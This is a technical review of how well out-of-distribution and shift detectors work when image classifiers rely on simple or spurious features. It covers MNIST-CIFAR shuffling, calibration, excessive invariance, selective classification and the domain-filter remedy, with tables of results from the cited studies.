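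The change is easy to detect from the images, even though it leaves no trace in the original network's scores. One suitable test trains a new classifier to distinguish old images from new ones. With equal numbers of both, its accuracy could reach at most 75%, which it would get by labeling every mismatched image new and every matched image old. Another test classifies the two halves of each image separately and compares the results. GoogLeNet is 95.4% accurate on the photographs alone, so its labels would differ from a perfect digit classifier's on about 5% of the original images and about 50% of the shuffled ones. In a batch of 20, that is roughly one disagreement before the shift and ten after it.

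Shah and colleagues drew the same conclusion about methods that detect shift from logits or softmax probabilities, which they wrote "may themselves fail due to extreme SB" (simplicity bias). They inferred this from the shuffling experiments and did not run any detector on a benchmark. The inference is sound for shifts that leave the simple feature unchanged, but the experiments don't show how common such shifts are in practice.

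### Changes that can still show

Many real shifts alter several features at once. A new camera, for example, may change colour, sharpness and contrast together. If any of these changes affects the simple feature, the scores can move, but they may move in an unhelpful direction. If the new images showed the digits more clearly, the logit difference might grow from 10 to 12, and a detector that flags low confidence would score the new images as more normal than the old ones.

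The invariance may also be narrower than the argument requires. Shah and colleagues replaced photographs of automobiles and trucks only with other photographs from the dataset. A network could pass this test and still respond to a photograph of a frog or to random noise.

Detectors that use the activations may detect a change even when the output is invariant to it. In the two-activation network from the previous section, h₁ encodes the digit, h₂ encodes the vehicle, and the last layer uses only h₁. The class averages are (1, 1) for a 0 with an automobile and (−1, −1) for a 1 with a truck. Suppose both activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class. A typical ID image then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 2. A 0 with a truck has activations near (1, −1), where the squared distance to either class average is about (2/0.1)² = 400. The detector would flag this image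 even though its logits are normal.

If h₂ were a second copy of the digit, the same image would land near (1, 1) and the detector would accept it. Reading the activations therefore helps only to the extent that they still encode the feature after training, and they may not. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The activations for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537 in detecting them.

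The activations of large networks hold some useful information that the confidence lacks. Shin and Kim removed the 512 directions in which the activations varied most, then measured how far the remainder lay from that of training images in the predicted class. They combined this distance with the maximum softmax probability and tested how well the result ranked correct predictions above wrong ones. Over five networks and many kinds of shift, the combination did at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons. Some gains were small, such as 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of ViT-B/16. The experiments also tested detection of wrong predictions rather than OOD inputs, and they don't establish that any of these networks had ignored a feature completely.

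*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) goes further and trains a separate network on the activations of successive layers, arguing that mistakes caused by a learned shortcut can look just like correct predictions in the output. Training such a detector requires examples of failures, which a user may not have for a feature nobody knows the network is ignoring.

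### When the shortcut stays and the object disappears

A related failure occurs when an OOD input contains the spurious feature but not the core one. A picture of a lake with no bird still has the water that a classifier may associate with waterbirds. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) studied such inputs in theory and in experiments in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

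The theory concerns classifiers trained on data from several environments, such as different places where people photograph birds. Core features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, while the strength of the spurious features varies. Some training methods search for an "invariant" classifier, one whose weights are optimal in every environment. This differs from the invariance discussed so far, because such a classifier gives the background the same weight in every environment, but that weight need not be zero.

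Ming and colleagues model two classes, labeled 1 and −1, with core and spurious features that follow bell curves whose averages depend on the label. They show that if there are no more environments than spurious features, and the averages of the spurious features in different environments are linearly independent, then some combination of the spurious features, u, is equally informative in every environment. A classifier that uses u alongside the core features has the same optimal weights in every environment, so a method that selects for invariance would accept it. It can also be more accurate than a classifier that uses only the core features.

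Now take an OOD input whose core features point to neither class. If both classes are equally common, the classifier gives class 1 the probability

1/(1 + exp(−2βu))

where β is a positive constant that measures how informative u is. With β = 1, a value of u = 0 gives 50%, and u = 2.3 gives 99%. The theorem states that a suitable u exists for any confidence below 100%. Such values need not be extreme. If u has a standard deviation of 1, its average in class 1 is also 1, and about one in ten training examples of that class has a value of 2.3 or more. An ordinary lake could therefore be enough for a confident prediction of "waterbird".

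A classifier that used only the core features would give this input a probability of 50%, so the theorem does not apply to it. That probability is guaranteed only if the OOD object has nothing in common with either class. A boat shaped somewhat like a duck could still get a confident answer.

Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on images of waterbirds and landbirds, varying how often the background matched the bird. They tested the energy score on landscapes that had no birds but kept the spurious feature, and on unrelated images such as house numbers and indoor scenes.

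| Background matches the bird | FPR@95, landscapes without birds | FPR@95, unrelated images (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 19% |
| 70% | 74% | 37% |
| 90% | 74% | 51% |

At 50%, the background does not help predict the label, yet the detector still accepted 60% of the empty landscapes. Much of the difficulty therefore has another cause, perhaps that these pictures resemble the training data. A stronger correlation raised the share accepted to 74%, but that share varied by about 12 percentage points between training runs, almost as much as the rise. The classifiers' predictions are clearer evidence that they used the background. The classifiers labelled 94% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 81% of the empty land scenes as landbirds.

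Ming and colleagues also compared scores computed from the network's output with scores computed from its activations. The table gives the FPR@95 for three tasks. In the face task, the network had to recognise grey hair. Of the people with grey hair, 83% were men, and the OOD inputs that kept the spurious feature were bald men. The Gram score checks whether the activations correlate with one another in the usual way.

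| Task and OOD inputs | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Mahalanobis distance | Gram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, spurious feature kept | 43% | 30% | 15% | 4% |
| Coloured digits, unrelated images | 3% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Birds, spurious feature kept | 75% | 74% | 69% | 58% |
| Birds, unrelated images | 48% | 37% | 1% | 1% |
| Faces, spurious feature kept | 84% | 71% | 79% | 81% |
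| Faces, unrelated images | 23% | 14% | 2% | 3% |

Reading the activations nearly solved the problem of detecting unrelated images and helped considerably with coloured digits that kept the spurious feature. It helped only modestly with empty landscapes, and the energy score did best on bald men. A detector can therefore read the activations and still fail to detect that what the classifier was supposed to recognise is missing.

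None of these networks was completely invariant to the core feature. With a 90% match, the AUROC for empty landscapes was still 0.80, above the 0.5 that complete invariance would produce if the backgrounds had the same distribution as in training. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the output of such networks depends on the bird as well as the background.

### Testing batches of outputs

Batch tests on classifier outputs have a good record, which at first seems to conflict with the argument above. They began as a way to detect label shift, in which the classes become more or less common while the inputs within each class stay the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, which makes the disease more common but doesn't change how it looks on an X-ray.

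Suppose a classifier flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. If a share q of patients have the disease, the share it flags is

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

A rise in flagged patients from 14% to 18% then means that the share with pneumonia has doubled from 5% to 10%. The calculation works even with an inaccurate classifier, as long as it flags the two groups at different rates. If it flagged half of each group, it would flag 50% of all patients regardless of how many had pneumonia. For any number of classes, Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the distribution of classes does, provided that the classifier's confusion matrix (the table of how often it predicts each class for each true class) is invertible.

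Extreme simplicity bias doesn't stop this test from detecting label shift. If automobiles became more common in MNIST-CIFAR and still came with a 0, the share of 0s would rise and the network would predict automobiles more often. The test fails on the shuffled digits because automobiles now look different from those in training, so the shift is not a label shift. The classes remain equally common, as do the predictions, and the test would correctly report no change in class proportions even though half of the predictions were wrong. Lipton and colleagues state the general limit that identical output distributions do not imply identical input distributions, although the converse holds.

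Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried the approach on other kinds of shift. They rotated, moved and zoomed images of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 objects, added noise or adversarial changes, and removed examples of one class. They compared tests on the softmax outputs of a ResNet-18 with tests on raw pixels and on several compressed versions of the images, and the softmax outputs worked best overall. With 100 new images, tests on individual softmax outputs detected 47% of the shifts, compared with 36% for tests on individual pixels. With 1,000 images, the figures were 70% and 54%.

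Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an input distribution can shift while its compressed version stays the same, but they speculate that such shifts are "exceedingly unlikely" unless constructed deliberately. The MNIST-CIFAR results cast some doubt on this. The dataset is artificial, but nobody designed the shuffles to fool a particular network, and ordinary training still produced one whose output did not reflect them. The shifts tested in *Failing Loudly* don't establish how rare such cases are, because rotation, noise and missing classes would disturb almost any feature a classifier might use.

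Two other results from the same experiments bear on ignored features. When the researchers used a kernel test, which compares all the numbers jointly, the best compressed version came from an autoencoder with random, untrained weights. It detected 61% of shifts with 1,000 images, against 50% for softmax outputs. A network that has never trained on the labels has had no reason to discard redundant features. (For handwritten digits and objects, this was an advantage in one type of test only.)

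They also proposed a way to find out whether a shift is harmful. The method is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, have a person label the inputs that the classifier most confidently identifies as new, and check the original network's predictions on those. In the MNIST-CIFAR example, these inputs would be the mismatched images. The original network would get all of them right if the photographs had changed and all of them wrong if the digits had, so a handful of labels would show which had changed, which no amount of unlabelled data could do.

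### Later methods

Researchers have since applied output tests in hospitals. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a monitor that tracks the predicted probabilities of 14 diseases on chest X-rays and can detect shifts such as the one caused by COVID-19. Fourteen outputs probably depend on more features than two do, so fewer changes would leave all of them unaffected.

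Other methods use more than the original classifier's output. Detectron, described in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025), trains new classifiers to disagree with the original on the new inputs while agreeing with it on familiar data. If this is difficult to achieve, the new inputs probably resemble the old ones. On the shuffled MNIST-CIFAR images, a new classifier could succeed by using the vehicle, which agrees with the digit on every training image but not on the mismatched ones. Training this way can therefore push a network to learn the feature that the original ignored. These sources don't test Detectron on this dataset, though, and *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that its own related test has low power against some shifts that reduce accuracy.

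*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) tests for changes in how much each part of the input contributes to the prediction. This gives more detail than the prediction alone, but it is unlikely to help when changing a feature never affects the output, because that feature's contribution should be zero both before and after the shift.

Tests on the inputs avoid the problem, but they must process far more data. Pullu and colleagues reproduced part of *Failing Loudly*, then ran joint tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from an online shop, with artificial shifts inserted. Their best method, a fast approximation of a kernel test, detected 80.4% of the strong shifts with a false alarm rate of 3.2%. It was unreliable when the shift altered less than 0.6% of the labels. Kernel tests also lose power as the number of dimensions grows, and the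 table had only 11 columns, whereas an MNIST-CIFAR image has 6,144 numbers.

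## What does a high confidence output tell a user?

Under extreme simplicity bias, high confidence means only that the simple feature is clear. In MNIST-CIFAR, it means that the digit was easy to read. Shah and colleagues say that, ideally, a network should be highly confident only if all the predictive features agree. A doctor who reads "pneumonia, 99%" would likewise want the figure to mean that all the evidence in the X-ray points to pneumonia.

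### When the features conflict

Suppose a network for MNIST-CIFAR uses only the digit, reads it correctly in 99% of images and gives every prediction a confidence of 99%. On ordinary test images, its confidence matches its accuracy. Now suppose that in use the vehicle determines the right answer, and the digit contradicts it in 20% of images. The network is still right on 99% of the matching images, but on only 1% of the conflicting ones, where it happens to misread the digit. Its accuracy is

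0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.794

or about 79%. Its average confidence is still 99%, because the digits are as legible as before.

A network that gave both features equal weight would be less confident when they conflicted. Suppose each feature adds 4.6 to the logit difference in favour of the class it indicates. When the features agree, the difference is 9.2 and the confidence is 99.99%. When they conflict, the difference is 0 and the confidence is 50%, so a user who checked every image with confidence below 90% would find every image where the features conflict.

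If the vehicle added only 0.5, the confidence would be 99.4% when the features agree and 98.4% when they conflict. The network would predict the digit's class in both cases, and few users would notice the difference in confidence.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Developers usually check this on held-out ID data. If the confidence is too high, a common correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T. With T = 2, logits of 3 and 1 become 1.5 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73.

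The digit-only network is already calibrated on held-out images, because the features agree there, so this procedure would leave it unchanged. If the developers had labelled images from actual use, they would choose a T of about 3.4, which would lower the confidence to 79.4% to match the accuracy. But rescaling the logits can't add information about the vehicle, so every image would get the same 79.4%, even though the network is right on 99% of the matching images and 1% of the conflicting ones.

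Ordinary overconfidence is a different problem. A network might be 99% confident on held-out images but right on only 90% of them. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that language models' logit-based confidence in factual answers was consistently too high. Held-out data can reveal this error, and rescaling can often reduce it, but the same check detects no error in the digit-only network.

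Calibration can help more if developers have examples of the conflict and know which ones they are. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) studies classifiers that return a set of labels instead of one. The method uses held-out data to choose a threshold so that about 90% of the sets contain the right label. When a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds used one threshold for all images, its sets contained the right label for 89% of images overall but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land. Using a separate threshold for each combination of bird and background raised the 51% to 85% without retraining the classifier.

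The improvement required larger sets. The average set for waterbirds on land grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28, and with only two classes, a set containing both labels doesn't help a user identify the bird. The sets would grow much more for the digit-only network. It can't distinguish conflicting images from the rest, so to cover 90% of the conflicts, it would have to add the label that contradicts the digit to about 90% of all sets. The method also needs some conflicts in the calibration data. Each conflicting combination made up 2.5% of these data in the bird experiment, but the original MNIST-CIFAR contains no conflicts.

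### Changing the image without changing the output

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) investigated how much of an image can change while a network's output stays exactly the same. They built an image classifier from invertible layers, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers from which the image can be recovered exactly. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers serve as the logits. The rest, which they call nuisance variables, play no part in the classification.

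They took the logits from one picture and the nuisance variables from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image. It looked like the second picture but had exactly the same logits as the first, and therefore the same confidence in every class. This worked for almost any pair of images, both for handwritten digits and for ImageNet. The network was a reasonable classifier for its time, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet, compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18.

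An ordinary ResNet-152 can't run backwards, so they adjusted the pixels of one picture step by step until the network gave it approximately the same logits as another picture. The result was much the same.

These images are weaker evidence of ignored features than the shuffling tests, because their pixels are tuned to keep the logits the same. If someone replaced a goose with a dog without this tuning, an ImageNet classifier would normally change its answer. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the same image can count as either of two failures. Compared with the picture that supplied the logits, the content changed and the output didn't, so the network is too insensitive. But the network may also be too sensitive, because the image differs only slightly from the picture it resembles and yet gets a different output. In MNIST-CIFAR, ordinary photographs of the other vehicle left the output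 unchanged without any tuning.

### Why cross-entropy permits this

Their explanation uses mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Let y be the label, x the image, s the logits and n the nuisance variables. Since the network loses nothing,

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

The last term is the information about the label that the nuisance variables add once the logits are known. Training with cross-entropy increases I(y; s). In MNIST-CIFAR, the label contains one bit of information, and either the digit or the vehicle is enough to determine it. Once the logits encode the digit, the first term is one bit and the last is zero, so further training cannot increase I(y; s), and the vehicle can remain among the nuisance variables. If the digit later becomes unrelated to the label, the logits contain no useful information, but the nuisance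 variables still contain the whole bit.

The digit experiments fit this account. A separate classifier that read only the nuisance variables had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% error from the network's own logits.

Their proposed remedy, independence cross-entropy, adds an opponent. A second classifier tries to predict the label from the nuisance variables, and the network learns to classify correctly while making the opponent fail:

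minimise over the network, maximise over the opponent: −log p(y | s) + log q(y | n)

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and q is the probability the opponent assigns to it. Another term encourages the nuisance variables to be independent of the logits. Because the network can't discard information, removing information about the label from the nuisance variables should force all the predictive features into the logits.

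They prove that if the nuisance variables contain no information about the label in training, the logits will contain all the label information that remains in the image after certain shifts. The theorem also assumes that the logits and nuisance variables don't become more informative in combination. This assumption has a large effect in MNIST-CIFAR, where it excludes the following case. Suppose the logits encode the digit and the nuisance variables encode only whether the vehicle matches it. In training the two always match, so the nuisance variables contain no information about the label and the opponent fails, even though the logits still ignore the vehicle.

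The method was tested on two digit datasets, each with an extra clue to the class. In one, the position of a single pixel in the training images revealed the class, and the test images lacked this pixel. In the other, each class had its own background texture in training, and the test images had random textures. The table gives the error on these test images.

| Extra clue in training | ResNet, cross-entropy | Invertible network, cross-entropy | Invertible network, new objective |
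|---|---|---|---|
| Position of one pixel | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Background texture | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

The improvement of about 38 percentage points that the paper emphasises comes from comparing the new method with a ResNet. When both methods used the same architecture, the improvement was 22 points for the pixel and 14 for the texture. On ordinary digits, the new objective had almost no effect on accuracy, and replacing the nuisance variables changed a digit's style but not its identity. However, a classifier given only those variables still identified about 72% of the digits (chance is 10%), so the method had not removed all the label information from them.

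### Inputs that a network treats as equivalent

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues later studied the same problem in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). Model metamers are different inputs that produce nearly the same activations at some stage of a network. The researchers made them by adjusting random noise until its activations matched those of a natural image, then asked people to sort the results into 16 categories. For ten image classifiers, people did well on metamers from early stages but fell to near chance on those from the latest stages, which often looked like noise. The networks still recognised these metamers as well as they recognised the original photographs.

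Networks trained without labels had similar metamers, so training on class labels can't be the only cause. This is consistent with the information argument, which explains why cross-entropy permits excessive invariance but not why other training methods would prevent it.

In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) gradually changed the pixels of a goose photograph towards those of a Scottish terrier photograph. At each step, they removed the part of the change that would have affected a ResNet-50's confidence that the image showed a goose, then made a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final image looked like a terrier, but the network was still very confident that it showed a goose. It was also highly confident that blends of the goose photograph and the final image showed a goose. The method worked on vision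 transformers too.

For any network, there are many directions in which an image can be changed slightly while the network's confidence stays almost the same. Surprisingly, following these directions leads to images of completely different objects.

Training a network to resist small changes to its input can make excessive invariance worse. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, tried to turn handwritten digits into other digits using only changes small enough that robust classifiers were supposed to tolerate them. In a study with 40 people, one type of alteration changed the digit people saw in 55% of cases, and another did so in 21%. When people did see a different digit, robust classifiers agreed with them less than 58% of the time for the first type and less than 5% for the second. Confidence that stays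 stable under small changes is therefore not always a good sign, because some small changes should alter the answer.

### Agreement between networks

A user might compare the network's output with those of several independently trained networks on the same input. This would help detect many metamers, because Feather and colleagues found that other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Much of a network's excessive invariance is therefore specific to that network.

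Networks with different architectures can also rely on the same simple feature. On their synthetic datasets, Shah and colleagues found that fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks were vulnerable to essentially the same universal adversarial perturbation, because they all relied on the same coordinate. Agreement among such networks is therefore little evidence about the other coordinates.

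Suppose five digit-only networks vote, and each independently misreads 1% of digits. The majority almost never misreads one, so accuracy on matching images rises from 99% to nearly 100%. On conflicting images, where only a misreading gives the right answer, accuracy falls from 1% to nearly zero. Voting makes the digit reading more accurate but provides no evidence about the vehicle.

### What confidence can still support

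Confidence remains useful for errors that arise because the simple feature is unclear. Suppose 10% of the digits are blurred, and the digit-only network reads these correctly 60% of the time, with a confidence of 60%. If the system abstains on them and passes them to a person, accuracy on ordinary test images rises from 95.1% to 99%. In use, with the digit contradicting the vehicle in 20% of images, abstaining has a mixed effect:

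| Images | Accuracy on all predictions | Accuracy after abstaining on blurred digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digit and vehicle match | 95.1% | 99.0% |
| Digit and vehicle conflict | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| All images | 77.1% | 79.4% |

Performance improves overall but declines on the conflicting images, where a clearer digit makes the network both more confident and more likely to be wrong.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on five image and text datasets with known spurious features. Abstaining on the least confident predictions raised average accuracy on all five. But on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, accuracy fell in the group where the network did worst, so its more confident predictions about that group were more often wrong. On three other datasets, accuracy in the worst group sometimes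 rose and sometimes fell. On the fifth, a language task, answering only the most confident half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst.

One of the datasets contained chest X-rays of patients with fluid around a lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does worst on patients without a tube, who may be untreated and most in need of a diagnosis. For these patients, the network could confidently output "no fluid" simply because no tube is visible.

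Jones and colleagues also used group labels to train networks to achieve similar accuracy in every group. Abstaining improved these networks' accuracy in all groups. A confidence threshold can therefore work well when the network has learned to use the right features, but it is a poor substitute for learning them.

### Conflicting cues in recent models

Recent experiments confirm that an image classifier can look reliable on its training data and still fail on new images where a misleading clue contradicts the label. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested simple clues such as the brightness of the background. Accuracy on these new images could fall almost to zero, yet the networks often classified every training image with the same contradiction correctly, because they had memorised them.

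Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, identified these memorised examples by applying a fixed change to the input after training. The network's loss no longer distinguishes them from other examples by then, but the change flips its predictions on them far more often. Giving them more weight in training raised worst-group accuracy on the bird task from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. The same test might not reveal a conflict in a new image, because the network hasn't memorised that image and may follow the background, giving a wrong answer that the change doesn't flip.

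*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. It found that adding text to an image could move a model's internal representation almost as far as switching to a different image, even when the answer stayed the same. This is more encouraging for detectors that use activations than for those that use the answer.

A similar conflict arises for language models when a document contradicts what they learned in training. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by giving them false documents about 200 facts and asking them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The ratings depended mostly on how famous the subject was, and were typically 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among obscure subjects, whether a model had known the fact beforehand explained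 only about 2% of the variation in its ratings.

In one case, a document described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer agreed with this when the document came as a follow-up, but not when the model was told to rely on its own knowledge. The model rated its confidence as 4 both times, so the rating gave the user no sign of the conflict. This is not extreme simplicity bias, because the models tested could use both sources. Newer models have since replaced them and may do better.

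A model may also fail to report a contradiction in the question. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) inserted contradictions into 164 competition mathematics problems. One reasoning model, Skywork, didn't point out the contradiction in any of 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. The experiment didn't measure confidence, but a user who saw only that answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

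One remedy is to train a separate classifier to set the relative weight of the document and the model's own knowledge. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports better results from such a system than from any fixed rule. However, the classifier's calibration depends on the types of question and document in its training data, so a new type may require retraining.

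## How do detectors perform when the classifier was trained on a single domain?

Many classifiers in medicine, agriculture and satellite monitoring are trained on a single domain, meaning one kind of image. Features that all the training images share don't help such a classifier tell its classes apart, but a detector may need them to recognise a different kind of image, such as a street photograph among slides of colon tissue. Common detectors often do badly at this, even though it should be easy.

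*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang et al., December 2025) explains the failure with a theorem, measures it on 11 datasets and proposes a remedy. It defines domain features as the smallest set of features that reveals which domain an image belongs to, and requires them to be statistically independent of the features that determine its class. On colon slides, stain colours might be domain features and cell shapes might be class features.

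### The theorem

The theorem concerns an idealised kind of training called the information bottleneck. The network's representation z should keep what it needs to predict the label y, and as little else about the image x as possible. Training therefore minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where I is mutual information in bits and β sets how much prediction counts relative to compression. Suppose that all training images come from one domain and that z keeps everything the image reveals about the label. Yang and colleagues prove that the z with the lowest loss then contains no information about the domain features x_d, or I(x_d; z) = 0.

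The proof compares the sizes of possible representations. Those that keep the full label information all have the same I(z; y), so they can differ only in I(x; z). Because the image completely determines the representation, I(x; z) equals the number of bits in z, and the smallest of these representations is therefore optimal.

Suppose two diseases are equally common, so the label is one bit. A representation z of the disease alone takes one bit. If z also recorded whether the stain was light or dark, and the two stains were equally common, it would take two bits and have a higher loss. If z recorded only the stain, it would contain no information about the disease and would not meet the requirement. Mixing some stain information into a single bit would displace part of the disease information.

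Ordinary training may not compress the representation this far, because cross-entropy has no term that penalises extra bits. The independence assumption is also doubtful for real images, since a stain affects which cell structures are visible.

The theorem also doesn't fully support the conclusion about detectors, because it applies only to information measured on the training images. An activation could be 0 for every colon slide and 10 for every other kind of picture. It would be constant in training, so it would add no bits and wouldn't raise the loss, yet it would make a perfect detector. Compression alone therefore doesn't force a network to treat unfamiliar domains like the familiar one. A better reason to expect detectors to perform poorly is that training on labels does nothing to produce such an activation.

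### Partial loss

For networks that keep some domain information, Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which gives the lowest error rate that a limited amount of information allows. Suppose half of the inputs come from the training domain and half from elsewhere, and z reveals I bits about which is which. The error rate e of any detector that reads z must then satisfy

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I

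With no information, the error rate is 50%. With 0.1 bits it is at least 32%, and with 0.5 bits at least 11%.

A detector with an 11% error rate therefore proves that z contains at least half a bit of information about the domain. A high error rate doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the detector may be using it poorly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they don't measure the information directly. Even a good detector doesn't prove that z contains domain features, because a class feature could also reveal the change of domain. For example, an activation that responds to the shapes of cells might take an odd value on a street photograph.

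### The benchmark

The 11 datasets cover colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, diseased leaves, butterflies, food, clothing, household waste, rocks, playing cards and yoga poses. For each dataset, Yang and colleagues held out a random third of the classes, trained a classifier on the rest and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

The held-out classes serve as in-domain OOD inputs. For instance, a classifier trained on satellite images of housing and industry might be tested on an image of a forest. This procedure comes from *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025), which uses it to identify detectors that learn nothing about the classes. The out-of-domain inputs are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, three collections of everyday objects, and chest X-rays.

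The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels on a wide variety of images. They also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in the representation.

These experiments swap the roles of ID and OOD images in FPR@95. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (March 2026), a follow-up by the same team, defines it as the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of OOD images. The 2025 paper uses the same benchmark software and also counts rejected ID images as false positives. Random guessing still scores 95%, and lower is still better.

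The table gives the averages for the fine-tuned ResNet-50. They exclude the rock dataset, which Yang and colleagues treat as an outlier.

| Detector | FPR@95, held-out classes | FPR@95, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Energy | 65.3% | 41.4% |
| Nearest neighbour, classifier's activations | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbour, pretrained DINOv2 features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
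| Domain filter, then nearest neighbour | 64.3% | 2.5% |

A system that used softmax confidence would have to wrongly flag 39% of the images it was built for to catch 95% of the images from other domains. On satellite images, the rate of wrong flags was higher for detecting other domains (49.8%) than for detecting unfamiliar types of land (41.3%), although people would find the other domains far easier to spot.

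When the classifier was trained on colon tissue, softmax confidence had an average FPR@95 of 53.0% across eight out-of-domain datasets. The results ranged from 3.3% for chest X-rays to 96.1% for textures, which is no better than chance. The paper's abstract gives 53% as the result for MNIST digits, but its detailed table shows 38.2% for MNIST.

Yang and colleagues argue that nearby domains are also a problem, and cite a result of 41.0% for chest X-rays. This result is for ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large activations before computing the logits. The result for plain softmax confidence on the same X-rays was only 3.3%, so the difficulty depends on the detector as well as the domain.

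### The domain filter

The remedy adds a check before the ordinary detector:

1. A frozen copy of DINOv2 turns every training image into a list of features.
2. The method measures the distance from each training image to its 50th-nearest neighbour in the training set. It sets a threshold that 99% of these distances stay below.
3. If a new image lies further than this from its 50th-nearest training image, the system rejects it as out-of-domain.
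4. Otherwise, the image goes to an ordinary detector that reads the trained classifier's activations or logits.

The filter needs a separate representation because neither network is good at detecting both images from other domains and held-out classes. DINOv2 separates slides from street photographs almost perfectly, but it does poorly on held-out classes because it has never learned which differences between slides matter for diagnosis. The trained classifier has learned some of those differences but is worse at recognising other domains. Averaging the two scores would make the better one less accurate in each test. With the filter, DINOv2 can reject an image on its own, and the classifier's detector scores only the images that remain.

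On colon tissue, adding the filter reduced ReAct's FPR@95 from 61.2% to 0.7% on other domains and raised it slightly, from 39.0% to 40.6%, on held-out classes. The filter helped less when placed before the Mahalanobis distance, lowering the average FPR@95 over ten datasets from 16.2% to 11.8%. This is odd, because the filter is the same whichever detector follows it.

The filter rejects about 1% of ordinary ID images however good the second stage is, and it requires running a second network on every input. It is also sensitive to outliers in the training data. The rock dataset, for example, includes a photograph of a kitchen with a marble countertop, labeled as marble. Images like this raised the distance threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue, so the filter let many unrelated pictures through.

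Lowering the percentile from 99 to 98 reduced the FPR@95 for rocks from 52.5% to 27.9%, but caused the detector to reject about 2% of ID images. Raising it to 99.9 increased the FPR@95 to 60.1% for rocks, and from 2.5% to 7.7% on average for the other ten datasets.

DINOv2 may have seen similar pictures in pretraining, so Yang and colleagues included the chest X-rays as a test. They consider both X-rays and colon slides to be new to DINOv2, yet the pretrained features still separated the two with an FPR@95 of 0.1%.

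### What the activations still contain

The filter's success shows that DINOv2 features contain domain information, but not that training on labels removes it. Comparing DINOv2 before and after fine-tuning provides better evidence of that. With a nearest-neighbour detector, the average FPR@95 on other domains was 0.9% before fine-tuning and 25.4% after. On held-out classes, it improved from 79.7% to 61.9%. The architecture and detector type are the same, so training on a single domain must have made the representation less useful for recognising other domains.

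However, the loss is far from complete. For the ResNet-50 trained on kidney tissue, softmax confidence had an FPR@95 of 76.6% on other domains, but the Mahalanobis distance had only 3.8%. The activations must therefore have differed clearly between kidney tissue and other pictures, even though this difference had little effect on the confidence. On food, the two detectors were closer, at 63.7% and 52.1%.

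In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues report that a network's activations vary strongly along the directions that separate the classes and very little along the others. They measure this with the effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the variation. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations before its last layer, but after training on six classes of colon tissue, the effective rank of those activations was only 5.2.

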